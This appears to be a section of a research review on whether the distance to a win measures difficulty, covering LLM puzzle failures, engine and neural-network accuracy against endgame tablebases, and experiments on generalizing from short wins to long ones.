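One objection was that the models ran out of room. They could write at most 64,000 tokens (short chunks of text). At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000, and the instructions asked for the full list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer. So the objection seems right for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those with more than 12 discs. But it doesn't explain the failures with eight discs, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens and the first mistake typically came after 40 or 50 moves.

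*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes another objection, that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing with six or more pairs needs a boat that holds four people, but the models' boat held only three. The revised paper uses only smaller puzzles. The mistake was embarrassing, but most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved.

The objection most relevant to difficulty concerns the form of the answer. The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* describes a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

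Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They also gave the models an algorithm to follow, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This is good evidence for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm produces the moves directly, but much weaker evidence for Checker Jumping, where the algorithm is a general trial-and-error search and the model must still find the right moves.

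*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the collapse less dramatically, as a steady accumulation of small random errors. It asked models for the first moves of the ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that memorized solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed in the same way as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted this explanation. Shojaee and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when it always chose the most likely next token. This is compatible with the error model, because a transformer can make mistakes in its calculations even when its choice of tokens isn't random. The error model less easily explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten.

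### Results from 2026

Newer models get further without tools but still fail on long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each with five or six difficulty levels. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro still performed well at the higher levels. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct.

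The models did surprisingly well on the cube. All of them solved the first three levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. However, the paper's overview of the tasks lists the sequence of scrambling turns as the input. If the models were given that sequence, they could solve any cube, even one 20 turns from solved, by undoing the turns in reverse order, which requires no search.

A model can fail even a puzzle without real choices if the solution is long enough. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek R1 on Sokoban corridors with a single box, where the player only has to keep pushing in one direction. All three models became unreliable beyond about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues think the models mainly lost count of the squares.

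GPT-5-mini was also allowed to use a planning program that finds the shortest solution by itself. The model only had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and its descriptions had syntax errors in just 7 of 320 runs. But accuracy improved only modestly, because the model often got the length of the corridor wrong, which gave the program the wrong puzzle to solve.

Tools make a much larger difference when a model can use them for the whole calculation. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on an artificial task with an adjustable number of steps.

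| Steps | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

With tools, both models solved all ten short problems, and the success rate on long ones was 88% in one test, against 1% without tools. The task is not one of the classic puzzles, but the results show that strong models in 2026 still struggled to carry out long chains of steps unaided. The success of Sakana AI's cube programs depended on whether the code ran at all, and the three that worked solved every cube, however far it was from solved.

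### Where length ranks difficulty

Solution length can rank puzzles by difficulty if the solver uses the same method throughout and each move is about equally hard. A puzzle with a longer solution is then harder because, like a longer win, it offers more chances to make a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi comes close to meeting these conditions when a language model writes out every move. Rush Hour also fits when people solve it, although they can undo their mistakes. In Sokoban, the moves differ too much in difficulty, and length predicts difficulty only weakly even among puzzles of the same kind.

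Comparing the difficulty of two kinds of puzzle requires testing how often solvers get a move right in each. The results are specific to those solvers and the method they used. For example, the Tower of Hanoi is far easier for a model when it can write a program, though the length of the shortest solution does not change.

Utsho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by setting the levels of their nine puzzles so that the same level would be about equally demanding in each. Their results don't show equal difficulty, since every model solved the cube at level three but only two of the six solved Sudoku at level one. Shojaee and colleagues are more cautious and use puzzle size mainly to track a model's behaviour within each puzzle.

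## How closely engines and neural networks match perfect play

A tablebase lets researchers grade a chess program on every position in an ending, including those that have never occurred in a game. They need to count blunders separately from slow moves, which keep the win but take longer than necessary.

Moves that delay a win often don't prevent it. According to Haque (2021), the programs evolved by Lassabe and colleagues won all 17 rook endings in a test against a perfect defender, but took about 11 moves on average when 9 would have been enough. Many studies count only blunders, but a program can fail to win without making any.

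### A network that never blunders and rarely wins

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write neural networks for ten games by choosing every weight itself, without training them on any data. Two of the networks play chess endings, king and queen or king and rook against a bare king, and pick each move in a single pass without looking ahead. Garrido Merchán solved both endings by retrograde analysis and checked the two networks in every legal position with White to move. Each network then played 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the reply that was worst for the network.

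| | King and queen | King and rook |
|---|---|---|
| Longest win | 10 moves | 16 moves |
| Mates in one found | 100% | 84.9% |
| Moves that brought mate closer | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Games that lost the piece for nothing | 0% | 58.5% |
| Games won | 9.1% | 0.6% |

The queen network never gave an avoidable stalemate and never let the opposing king capture its queen. Those are the only mistakes that turn this win into a draw, so its blunder rate was zero. But about 61% of its moves brought mate no closer, and most games reached the 30-move limit.

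Another language model, Grok 4.7, wrote its own networks for the two endings, and which ending was harder for them depended on the opponent. Against a king that moved at random, the rook network won 41.5% of 200 games and the queen network 19.5%. Against perfect defence, the rook network won 1% and the queen network 10%.

Garrido Merchán concludes that such networks work when a single pass can identify the right move and fail when winning takes a long plan. The networks for several smaller games played perfectly, but most of them included a list of exceptions, positions whose correct move was stored. The chess networks had no such list. On a small Connect Four board, 751 of 104,399 positions needed an exception. A chess network with every position stored also plays perfectly, so the chess failures may be due to the missing list as much as to the length of the plan.

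### Leela Chess Zero against the tables

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The raw network plays the move with the highest probability. In normal use the program also runs a tree search, in which each simulation follows promising moves and usually evaluates one new position.

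Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested a strong and a weak version of the network on nine endings with three or four pieces. The weak version came from early in training. They left out lost positions and any others where all legal moves lead to the same result. Haque also tested a 1% random sample of KQRKQ, queen and rook against queen. These are the numbers of blunders per million positions:

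| Ending | Weak network, raw | Strong network, raw | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRKR | 73,000 | 104 | 0 | 0 |
| KQKR | 89,300 | 2,540 | 29 | 0.6 |
| KPKP | 100,300 | 4,410 | 89 | 11 |
| KQRKQ (sample) | not tested | 18,570 | 857 | 278 |

In the four-piece endings, a search of 400 simulations eliminated about 98% or more of the strong network's blunders. The higher error rates in KQRKQ suggest that extra pieces make perfect play harder, but this is only one five-piece ending. The tests used a 2021 version of Leela with small searches, so a current engine would probably make fewer mistakes.

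### What the averages hide

Average accuracy depends heavily on how many easy positions the test includes. If every legal move keeps the game value in 90% of positions, a program that blunders in a fifth of the others still scores 98%. Leaving out the positions where no move is a mistake helps, but many of the rest are still easy because the only blunders are obvious ones, such as giving away the queen.

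An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group of positions. In KQKR, the strong raw network blundered in 0.15% of won positions and 2.0% of drawn ones. Few of the positions are draws, so its overall blunder rate was only 0.25%.

Averages over a whole table are also a poor way to compare programs with people. They count every position once, however unlikely it is to occur, whereas Anderson and colleagues measured human errors in positions that players had reached. Leela's error rate may be lower partly because the positions it was tested on were easier.

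### Distance and Leela's errors

Drawn positions have no distance to a win, so Haque and colleagues used a measure they call decision depth. For a won position, this is the distance to mate in plies. For a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any losing move.

The raw network's errors were most common at decision depths with few positions in the tablebase, including some very low depths, so they did not simply increase with depth. Haque and colleagues suspect that the network had seen too few such positions in training. This is plausible, but they counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games.

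Decision depth mattered more with search. In KQKR, 400 simulations removed every error at low decision depths, leaving errors only at higher ones. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a 2024 talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, put the threshold at 35 plies. That threshold can't hold for every ending, because the same search missed a win at depth 23 in queen against queen. Above the threshold, errors didn't increase steadily with depth. In KQRKQ, they tended to be more common at greater depths, but the relationship was again irregular.

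This partly fits the idea that distance measures how far ahead a solver must look. But Leela searches some lines more deeply than others, so a given number of simulations doesn't correspond to a fixed search depth.

More search can temporarily make a decision worse. In one KQRKQ position with a decision depth of 43, Leela chose a winning rook move for the first 36 simulations. It then switched to moves that only draw and did not return to a winning move until after 80,187 simulations. Haque traces such mistakes to inaccurate estimates of the positions the search reaches.

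By contrast, the raw network found a winning move in the KQRKQ position with the longest win, which takes 131 plies. But White is in check there and has only four legal moves, two of which win, so a random player would succeed half the time.

### Endings that are hard for one engine and easy for another

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares Leela with Stockfish, a leading engine that normally relies on very fast search. It first tests the networks without search on endings with three to five pieces. The five-piece results again come from 1% samples.

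| Positions | Stockfish blunders | Leela blunders |
|---|---|---|
| KRKR, won | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| KQRKP, won | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| KBNKP, won | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| KBNKP, drawn | 7.5% | 3.55% |

Won positions in KRKR were harder than those in KQRKP for Stockfish's network, but easier for Leela's. Each group had hundreds of thousands of positions, so chance can't explain the difference.

Some of Stockfish's mistakes were surprisingly basic. In the endgame of king, queen and rook against king and pawn (KQRKP), White was attacking Black's last pawn in 87% of the won positions where Stockfish blundered, compared with 57.5% of the positions where it chose correctly.

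These results aren't a fair test of either program at full strength. Stockfish's network is designed to work with search, and Sadmine and colleagues set the engine to a rating of 2850, the highest its rating option allowed. Haque notes that Stockfish is programmed to play some weaker moves at lower skill settings, which may have added errors. The Leela network also seems weaker than the one from 2021. It missed 173 of 18,081 wins with a queen against a bare king, whereas the earlier network missed none. In four groups of positions where the programs had clearly differed, a search of up to 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' errors and narrowed the gap between them.

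Engines can also disagree when they do search. In a composed puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish found a forced mate after examining about 500 million positions. Leela had not found it after 60 million and gave the side with the forced mate only about a 6% chance of winning. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move. Because Leela examined far fewer positions, the puzzle is weak evidence about which program is better, but it shows how a selective search can neglect the right move.

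Go shows more clearly that difficulty can depend on the method. Late in a game, the board can split into regions that don't affect each other, and a solver can analyse each region separately and combine the results exactly. In the 2024 talk, Haque and colleagues describe a test of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 120 such endings that White can win by half a point. Playing White, the exact solver won all 120, while KataGo, searching 100 positions per move, won 109. In one position, KataGo missed the only winning move even after searching 200,000 positions.

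### Learning Connect Four and Hex

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares two ways of training a network, using exact solvers for Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board. AlphaZero uses tree search both to train and to play. Approximate value iteration trains a network only to estimate the value of a position. It repeatedly adjusts each estimate to match the best result the network predicts one move ahead, and it plays the move with the best predicted result.

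To measure the quality of a decision, they used

regret = average of (value of the position − value after the chosen move),

where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, always from the point of view of the player choosing the move. Turning a win into a draw therefore costs 1, and turning it into a loss costs 2. Slow moves cost nothing. A network that overrates every position by the same amount can still have zero regret, because it ranks the moves correctly.

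The researchers also had the programs play full games against the solvers and counted how often a program got a worse result than it would have with perfect play from the opening position. This test is much stricter because a perfect opponent exploits every blunder.

Value iteration evaluated positions more accurately than AlphaZero in both games. In Connect Four, its regret and share of spoiled games came close to those of the best AlphaZero versions, and in Hex it beat all of them on both measures. In matches against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move, scored from −1 to 1, it averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with AlphaZero's 512.

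The results against the two solvers are not directly comparable, because the solvers defend lost positions differently. The Connect Four solver delays a loss as long as possible, while the Hex solver determines only which side wins and plays arbitrarily once it is losing. A won game may therefore be easier for a program to finish in Hex than in Connect Four.

### Language models

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine language models on small solved games. Six smaller models played 100 games each of tic-tac-toe and Nim against a perfect opponent. In Nim, players take turns removing stones from one of several piles. The figures below exclude positions where every legal move was equally good.

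| Model | Sound moves, tic-tac-toe | Sound moves, Nim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% |

All six did better at Nim than at tic-tac-toe, although a game of Nim from this starting position can take 16 plies and a game of tic-tac-toe takes at most 9. One likely reason is that Nim, like the stone game, has a short winning rule.

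Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14 and try to collect three that add to 30. As with the different stories for the Tower of Hanoi, the disguise leaves distance and blunder potential unchanged. GPT-5 nano's share of sound moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, while GPT-5 mini's rose from 92.2% to 97.1%. The samples are small, but the disguise seems to have made the game harder for GPT-5 nano and possibly easier for GPT-5 mini.

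Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. At Connect Four, each won all ten games against a random player but lost all ten against a program that ran 5,000 search simulations per move, lasting only about ten of their own moves on average. Rada and Lisý thought Connect Four was too large for them to grade each move easily, so they reported no blunder rates. But *SPIN-Bench* (2025) had already used an exact solver to score language models' moves in Connect Four, and the solver that Boige and colleagues used takes less than a second per position.

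*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tests distance most directly. Twelve models played 119 composed Chinese chess positions, three times each, against a strong engine. The engine or a search restricted to checks had found a forced mate in each position, and the researchers reviewed every position by hand. These positions have no tablebase, so the distances are less certain than in the chess studies.

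With full information about the board, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games, GPT-5.5 won 9.0% and Qwen 3.7 Max won 6.2%. Success across all twelve models fell quickly as the mates got longer. The last column gives the chance of finding each correct move, calculated from the observed success rate by assuming that every move is equally hard and that no mistake can be recovered.

| Distance to mate | Winning side's moves | Games won | Implied chance per move |
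|---|---|---|---|
| 5 plies | 3 | 11.1% | 48% |
| 7 plies | 4 | 6.1% | 50% |
| 9 plies | 5 | 2.9% | 49% |
| 11 plies | 6 | 1.8% | 51% |

The implied chance hardly changes. The models may therefore have won fewer long games because they had more opportunities to go wrong, rather than because the individual moves were harder. The calculation is rough because it combines models of very different strength and because a player can sometimes recover from a mistake. The first move also seems to have been harder than the later ones. The models matched the engine's first move in only 26.1% of games and won 13.9% of the games where they did.

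Positions also differed in difficulty in ways that length alone may not explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the 119 positions at least once and 7 all three times. Chai and colleagues calculate that if every position had been equally hard for it, it would have won about 63 at least once and one or two all three times.

### Comparing the error curves

| Solver | Shorter wins | Longer wins |
|---|---|---|
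| Experienced Lichess players | about 3% of moves give up the win when mate is at most 15 plies away | over 20% when mate is more than 60 plies away |
| Leela, raw network | errors even at some very low depths | errors most common at depths with few positions |
| Leela, 400 simulations | almost no errors | some errors, but no steady increase |
| Twelve language models, Chinese chess | 11.1% of games won at 5 plies | 1.8% of games won at 11 plies |

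People and Leela with search both make more mistakes in long wins than in short ones, which is some evidence that distance to the win measures difficulty. But the human error rate rises fairly steadily with distance, while Leela's stays near zero up to a distance that varies by ending, and is irregular after that. The raw network's error rate doesn't follow distance closely at all. For language models, nobody has yet separated the difficulty of each move from the number of moves.

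The clearest disagreement is between the networks of Stockfish and Leela. For some pairs of endings, the one where Stockfish's network makes more errors is the one where Leela's makes fewer. Sadmine and colleagues did not sort these errors by distance to the win, so both networks may still make more errors on longer wins within each ending. Even then, the same distance could not mean the same difficulty in every ending.

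The tests also cover very different distances and positions. The Chinese chess mates take at most 11 plies, a range in which Leela with search hardly ever errs, but they are composed problems with a median of 14 pieces, while Leela's positions have at most five. A fair comparison would give people, engines and language models the same positions, matched for blunder potential as well as distance, and count blunders and slow moves separately. It could also include much longer wins, since the longest in any of these engine tests takes 131 plies, less than an eighth as long as the 549-move win.

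## Training on short wins and testing on long ones

Solved games allow a direct test of easy-to-hard generalization. A researcher sorts won positions by their distance from the win, trains a model only on the short wins, tests it on longer ones and plots its accuracy at each distance. The tablebase provides the correct answers for both the short and the longer wins.

KQKR, queen against rook, is a convenient size, with DTC values from 0 to 31 moves. Suppose the training set contains the positions up to distance 10, except for a random tenth that the researcher holds back. The model must first do well on the held-back positions to show that it has learned the task. Its results at distances 11 to 31 then show how far its skill extends beyond the training limit. A second copy, trained on the same number of positions drawn from all distances, shows how well the model could do with long examples.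 Its score is the "Hard" term in the measure that Hase and colleagues used for school questions.

### What could distort the curve

A player who picks legal moves at random has an expected accuracy of one minus the blunder potential, averaged over the test positions at each distance. This chance level is high in KQKR. If 7 of White's 22 legal moves give up the win, which is typical of Jansen's figures, a random player keeps the win 68% of the time. Measured against that level, a model that scores 75% at distance 20 has closed only about a fifth of the gap between chance and perfect play.

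Accuracy at keeping the win is also a coarse measure in this ending, because most of the blunders are obvious. A model that has learned only to avoid those would score close to 100% at every distance. The test should therefore count slow moves separately and record how long the model takes to win against a perfect defender. The chance of guessing the fastest move can vary a lot between positions. It was 17% in one of the two positions from Jansen's experiment and 3% in the other.

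Positions are spread very unevenly over the distances. *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (Bain and van Hoff, 1994) lists 27 positions in which Black is already mated, 4,553 in which Black loses in 14 moves and 390 in which Black loses in 16. Of the 7,506 positions at distances up to 10, 68% are at distances 8, 9 or 10. A training set of all these positions would contain few very short wins, and an average test score over the longer wins would mostly reflect distances 13 and 14. Drawing the same number of positions from each distance avoids both problems, though the rarest distances may have to be grouped.

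A KQKR position can have up to seven mirrored or rotated copies, all with the same distance, so a copy of a training position can't appear among the wins longer than 10, but it can appear among the held-back short wins. This would inflate the model's score on the short wins and make the drop beyond 10 look steeper than it is. Keeping only one copy of each position solves this. A harder problem is that a win in 11 may differ from some win in 10 by a single square. Testing a program that finds the most similar training position and copies its move would show how much of the model's success comes from such resemblances.

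A model may also have the answers stored. Garrido Merchán reports another attempt at the king-and-rook and king-and-queen endings, in which a language model built two networks for each ending. The networks with hand-derived rules could force mate from only 8.66% of the rook positions and 29.16% of the queen positions, while those with the solved distances built in forced mate from every position. If a stored table of distances stopped at the training limit, testing on longer wins would immediately reveal it.

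Large language models are harder to check because their training data probably includes endgame manuals. One remedy is to change a rule, for example by letting the rook move at most four squares, and solve the new ending by retrograde analysis. A table for a newly invented ending can't have been in the training data.

This kind of test also needs more than one training run, because results can vary widely between runs. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) trains networks on easy chess puzzles, Sudokus and prefix sums (running totals of a string of bits) and tests them on harder ones. One of its designs got every held-back easy prefix sum right at one learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, the same design averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points between runs.

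### How each distance leads to the next

This test is easier to pass than it looks, because every perfect move in a won position leads to a position closer to the end of the game. A win in 11 is one good move followed by a win in 10 or fewer, so a model that correctly evaluates the shorter wins can find the longer one by looking one move ahead.

In some KQKR positions, White is to move and wins in 11. In one such position, White might have 22 legal moves and Black 15 replies to each. The training covered no positions like this one, but the model can examine the 330 positions that may arise two plies later. For at least one of White's moves, all 15 replies lead to wins in 10 or fewer. The model plays such a move and grades the position as a win in 11.

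In a position that White wins in 12, the right move allows at least one reply that leads to a win in 11, which the model does not recognise directly. It can apply the first step to each of the 330 positions, and so examine 330 × 330 ≈ 109,000 positions. Reaching distance 31 this way takes 21 steps and about 10⁵³ positions. But if the model learns from its own grades for distance 11 before moving on to distance 12, each new position again needs only 330 evaluations. This is retrograde analysis with a network in place of the table, and resembles the value iteration that Boige and colleagues used for Connect Four and Hex.

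The method also requires the model to recognise when a position is *not* a short win, but a training set of short wins contains no examples of such positions. The model might mistake a win in 25 for a win in 8 and steer towards it. The researcher can add longer wins and draws labelled "not within 10", but then the long positions are no longer entirely new to the model.

Errors also compound. If the model recognises each short win 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵) of confirming a good move that allows 15 replies. In the worst case, only one move wins and all 15 replies delay the loss as long as possible, so the second step succeeds 10% of the time (0.86¹⁵). Success is more likely in real positions, because White usually has several winning moves and most replies lose faster.

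A model that plays well at distance 20 may therefore have found a regularity that holds at any distance, like the multiples of four in the stone game, or it may have learned to judge short wins and applied that judgement ten times in a row. The second is still a kind of generalization, since the model has to repeat the judgement correctly. But a programmer can get the same result by attaching an ordinary search to a model that only knows short wins, so this repetition is weak evidence that the model understands long ones.

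Limiting computation helps distinguish a learned regularity from repeated lookahead. Without search, a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computation per move. If its accuracy stays level up to distance 31, it has probably learned a regularity. If accuracy drops at some distance, and the drop moves outwards as the network gets more steps, repeated lookahead is the better explanation. The natural baseline is the short-win model with search added. If another model does no better with the same amount of computation, its results are not evidence of any ability beyond that baseline.

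### From rook endings to recurrent networks

Learning an ending one distance at a time is an old idea. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) contains 28,056 positions, described only by the coordinates of the three pieces. Michael Bain divided the task into separate problems, one for draws and one for each distance from 0 to 16. A program learning to recognise distance *d* used all positions at greater distances as counterexamples. Ross Quinlan later used Foil, a program that learns logical rules, to find a complete and correct solution. The distances are exact, but the training included long wins, so the work doesn't test extrapolation.

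Research on extrapolation grew quickly with recurrent networks, which run the same block of layers repeatedly and so can take more steps on a harder problem without retraining. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with the 20 steps used in training, and over 70% with 25.

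If these networks ran for too long, they lost answers they had already found, a weakness that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. To fix this, Bansal and colleagues fed the original problem back in at every step, so that it stayed available to the network. They also trained the network to improve partial solutions from random starting points, which kept it from relying on a particular number of steps. The new networks, still trained only on 9×9 mazes, solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, while the older design and ordinary networks solved none. With 2,000 steps, they also solved 74 of 100 mazes on a 201×201 grid, and 20 of the 26 failures had just one wrong pixel.

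Progress on chess was much smaller. Both teams trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a Lichess collection, all rated below 1,385, and asked only for the first move. On the next 100,000 puzzles, the best recurrent networks of Bansal and colleagues found 82.7% of the moves, compared with 61.2% for ordinary networks of equal depth. The recurrent networks already had about half of this lead on easy puzzles held out from training, where the scores were 94.2% and 83.2%. On much harder puzzles, the accuracy of all the networks seemed to reach a limit.

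The ceiling is hard to interpret because a human puzzle rating doesn't measure how many moves away the win is. A puzzle rated just above the ceiling might be a mate in two. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that the ratings may be poor proxies for how much computation a puzzle requires. The chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* have the same limitation.

### What the maze networks had learned

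In the maze results, size is also only a proxy for solution length, since a large maze can have a short solution. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, retested the best network from Bansal and colleagues on mazes that differed in ways other than size. With 3,000 steps, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99, as long as they otherwise resembled the training mazes. When the starting point could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% even on 9×9 mazes. Adding loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and extra steps did not restore it.

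The failures suggest that the network was doing something close to dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly blocks dead ends until only the route remains. The method works only in mazes without loops. Across 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched the method's 98.8% of the time, including its mistakes. They differ when the start has several neighbours, which causes trouble for the network but not for dead-end filling.

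So the network seems to have learned a short local rule, for which distance hardly matters. If the method fills all dead ends at the same time, the number of steps depends on the longest wrong branch, not on the length of the solution. Maze size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a maze is for this network, which can fail on a small maze with a loop. Training on mazes with loops improved overall accuracy, but the networks then extrapolated less well to larger mazes.

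Other recent work gets closer to measuring length itself. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) trained a network on 39×39 mazes to output at most the first 100 steps of a route. To solve longer routes, it moved the starting point to the end of the network's valid route and ran the network again. This is chaining in its simplest form, with an outside program handling the repetition. Accuracy was nearly perfect at every route length on 39×39 mazes and tapered off on 99×99 mazes. The training mazes included longer routes, so the network had trained on the first 100 steps of those too.

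*LoopFit* (2026) adds repeated refinement to an image-generating network. It compares mazes on grids of the same size, so solution length varies while maze size does not. The median solution takes 202 moves in its standard set and 609 in its hard set, where the method solved nine more mazes out of 100 than its strongest rival. On another hard set, made up of boards whose shortest paths are 100 moves, it solved 91 of 100, eight more than the rival. These results measure performance on long paths but do not isolate the effect of training on short ones.

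Networks without recurrence tend to do worse. The models in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) failed on mazes with more junctions and corridors than those in training. They improved when they also trained on a related task at greater lengths, such as tracing a depth-first search through the maze. This could confound a tablebase experiment, because a model trained on short KQKR wins may have learned longer play from another ending.

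*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) sorts Sudoku puzzles by the number of empty cells. Its recurrent network solved every test puzzle with 45 to 51 empty cells, but only 90.9% of all test puzzles at the same computing budget. The number of empty cells is a kind of solution length, since a solver has to fill in each one, but it does not measure how much reasoning each entry takes.

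*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a result from outside games that fits the idea of chaining well. It trained recurrent networks on questions that require combining several facts in sequence. The networks took a long time to learn short chains and then quickly mastered much longer ones, as expected if the hard part is discovering the step that repeats. More repetitions in training generally allowed longer chains, though networks trained with seven and eight repetitions both reached 16 facts.

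### Lookahead inside chess networks

A network can also look ahead within a single pass, without a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of this in the network that Leela Chess Zero uses to choose moves. They took 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, that square held important information.

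The square where the player's *second* move would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing the network's activity at that square in one of the later layers typically lowered the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would lower it to only about 37%. A simple classifier could also identify the second move's landing square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when it used an untrained network.

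*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the player's third and fourth moves, five and seven plies into the line. The signal weakened with distance, and the fourth move seemed to be near the limit. Corrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to another good line, so it appears to evaluate alternatives. Both studies call a single ply a "move", so Cruz's "seven moves ahead" is about four moves in ordinary chess terms.

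Accuracy falls with distance over the same range. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Leela network without search on Lichess mate puzzles. The last column below assumes that a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right and that all moves are equally hard.

| Mate in | Puzzles solved | Implied chance per move |
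|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 93.3% |

Even on that assumption, longer mates contain harder moves, whereas in the Chinese chess results the implied chance stayed at about 50%. There is no sudden drop at mate in five, whose last move lies beyond the limit that Cruz found, though the two studies used different networks. The distances are true ones, but the table doesn't measure extrapolation, because Leela trained on whole games with wins of every length. Lin and colleagues also didn't match the puzzles for blunder potential.

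A wrong move doesn't prove that the lookahead failed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared in a middle layer, but the network then switched to a safer one. Of the 8,648 such puzzles they studied closely, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and nearly a quarter were mates in two. The network still showed signs of lookahead in these puzzles, and it solved 71.7% of them when the researchers pushed its activity away from safe play. An accuracy curve can therefore underestimate how far a network looks ahead, particularly if long wins more often need an unnatural move.

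Networks that play Sokoban show most clearly how a plan grows step by step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted a network's actions about 50 steps in advance from its internal activity. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time for more computation. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and that the network can prune a failing branch. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a similar network trained on levels with four boxes also formed plans in levels with five or six. These networks seem much more likely to be looking ahead repeatedly than using a rule that makes lookahead unnecessary.

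Other tests change the kind of position rather than the distance to a win. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a chess network kept to legal moves in very unfamiliar positions, but was weaker than search programs at Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

### What a clean tablebase experiment would add

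| Work | What makes a problem harder | Exact distance? | Harder problems kept out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, king and rook against king | moves to the win | yes | no |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues; Bansal and colleagues, mazes | size of the grid | no | yes |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues; Bansal and colleagues, chess | human puzzle rating | no | yes |
| *Continuous Thought Machines* | length of the route | yes | no, only cut short |
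| *Extrapolation by Association*, mazes | number of nodes in the maze | no | yes, for the main task |
| Lin and colleagues | moves to mate, up to five | yes | no |

Unlike these experiments, the KQKR design combines an exact distance with a training set that stops at a known distance, leaving 21 longer distances for testing. It also grades every legal move, so a researcher can tell whether a model that fails at distance 20 gives up the win or keeps it without making progress.

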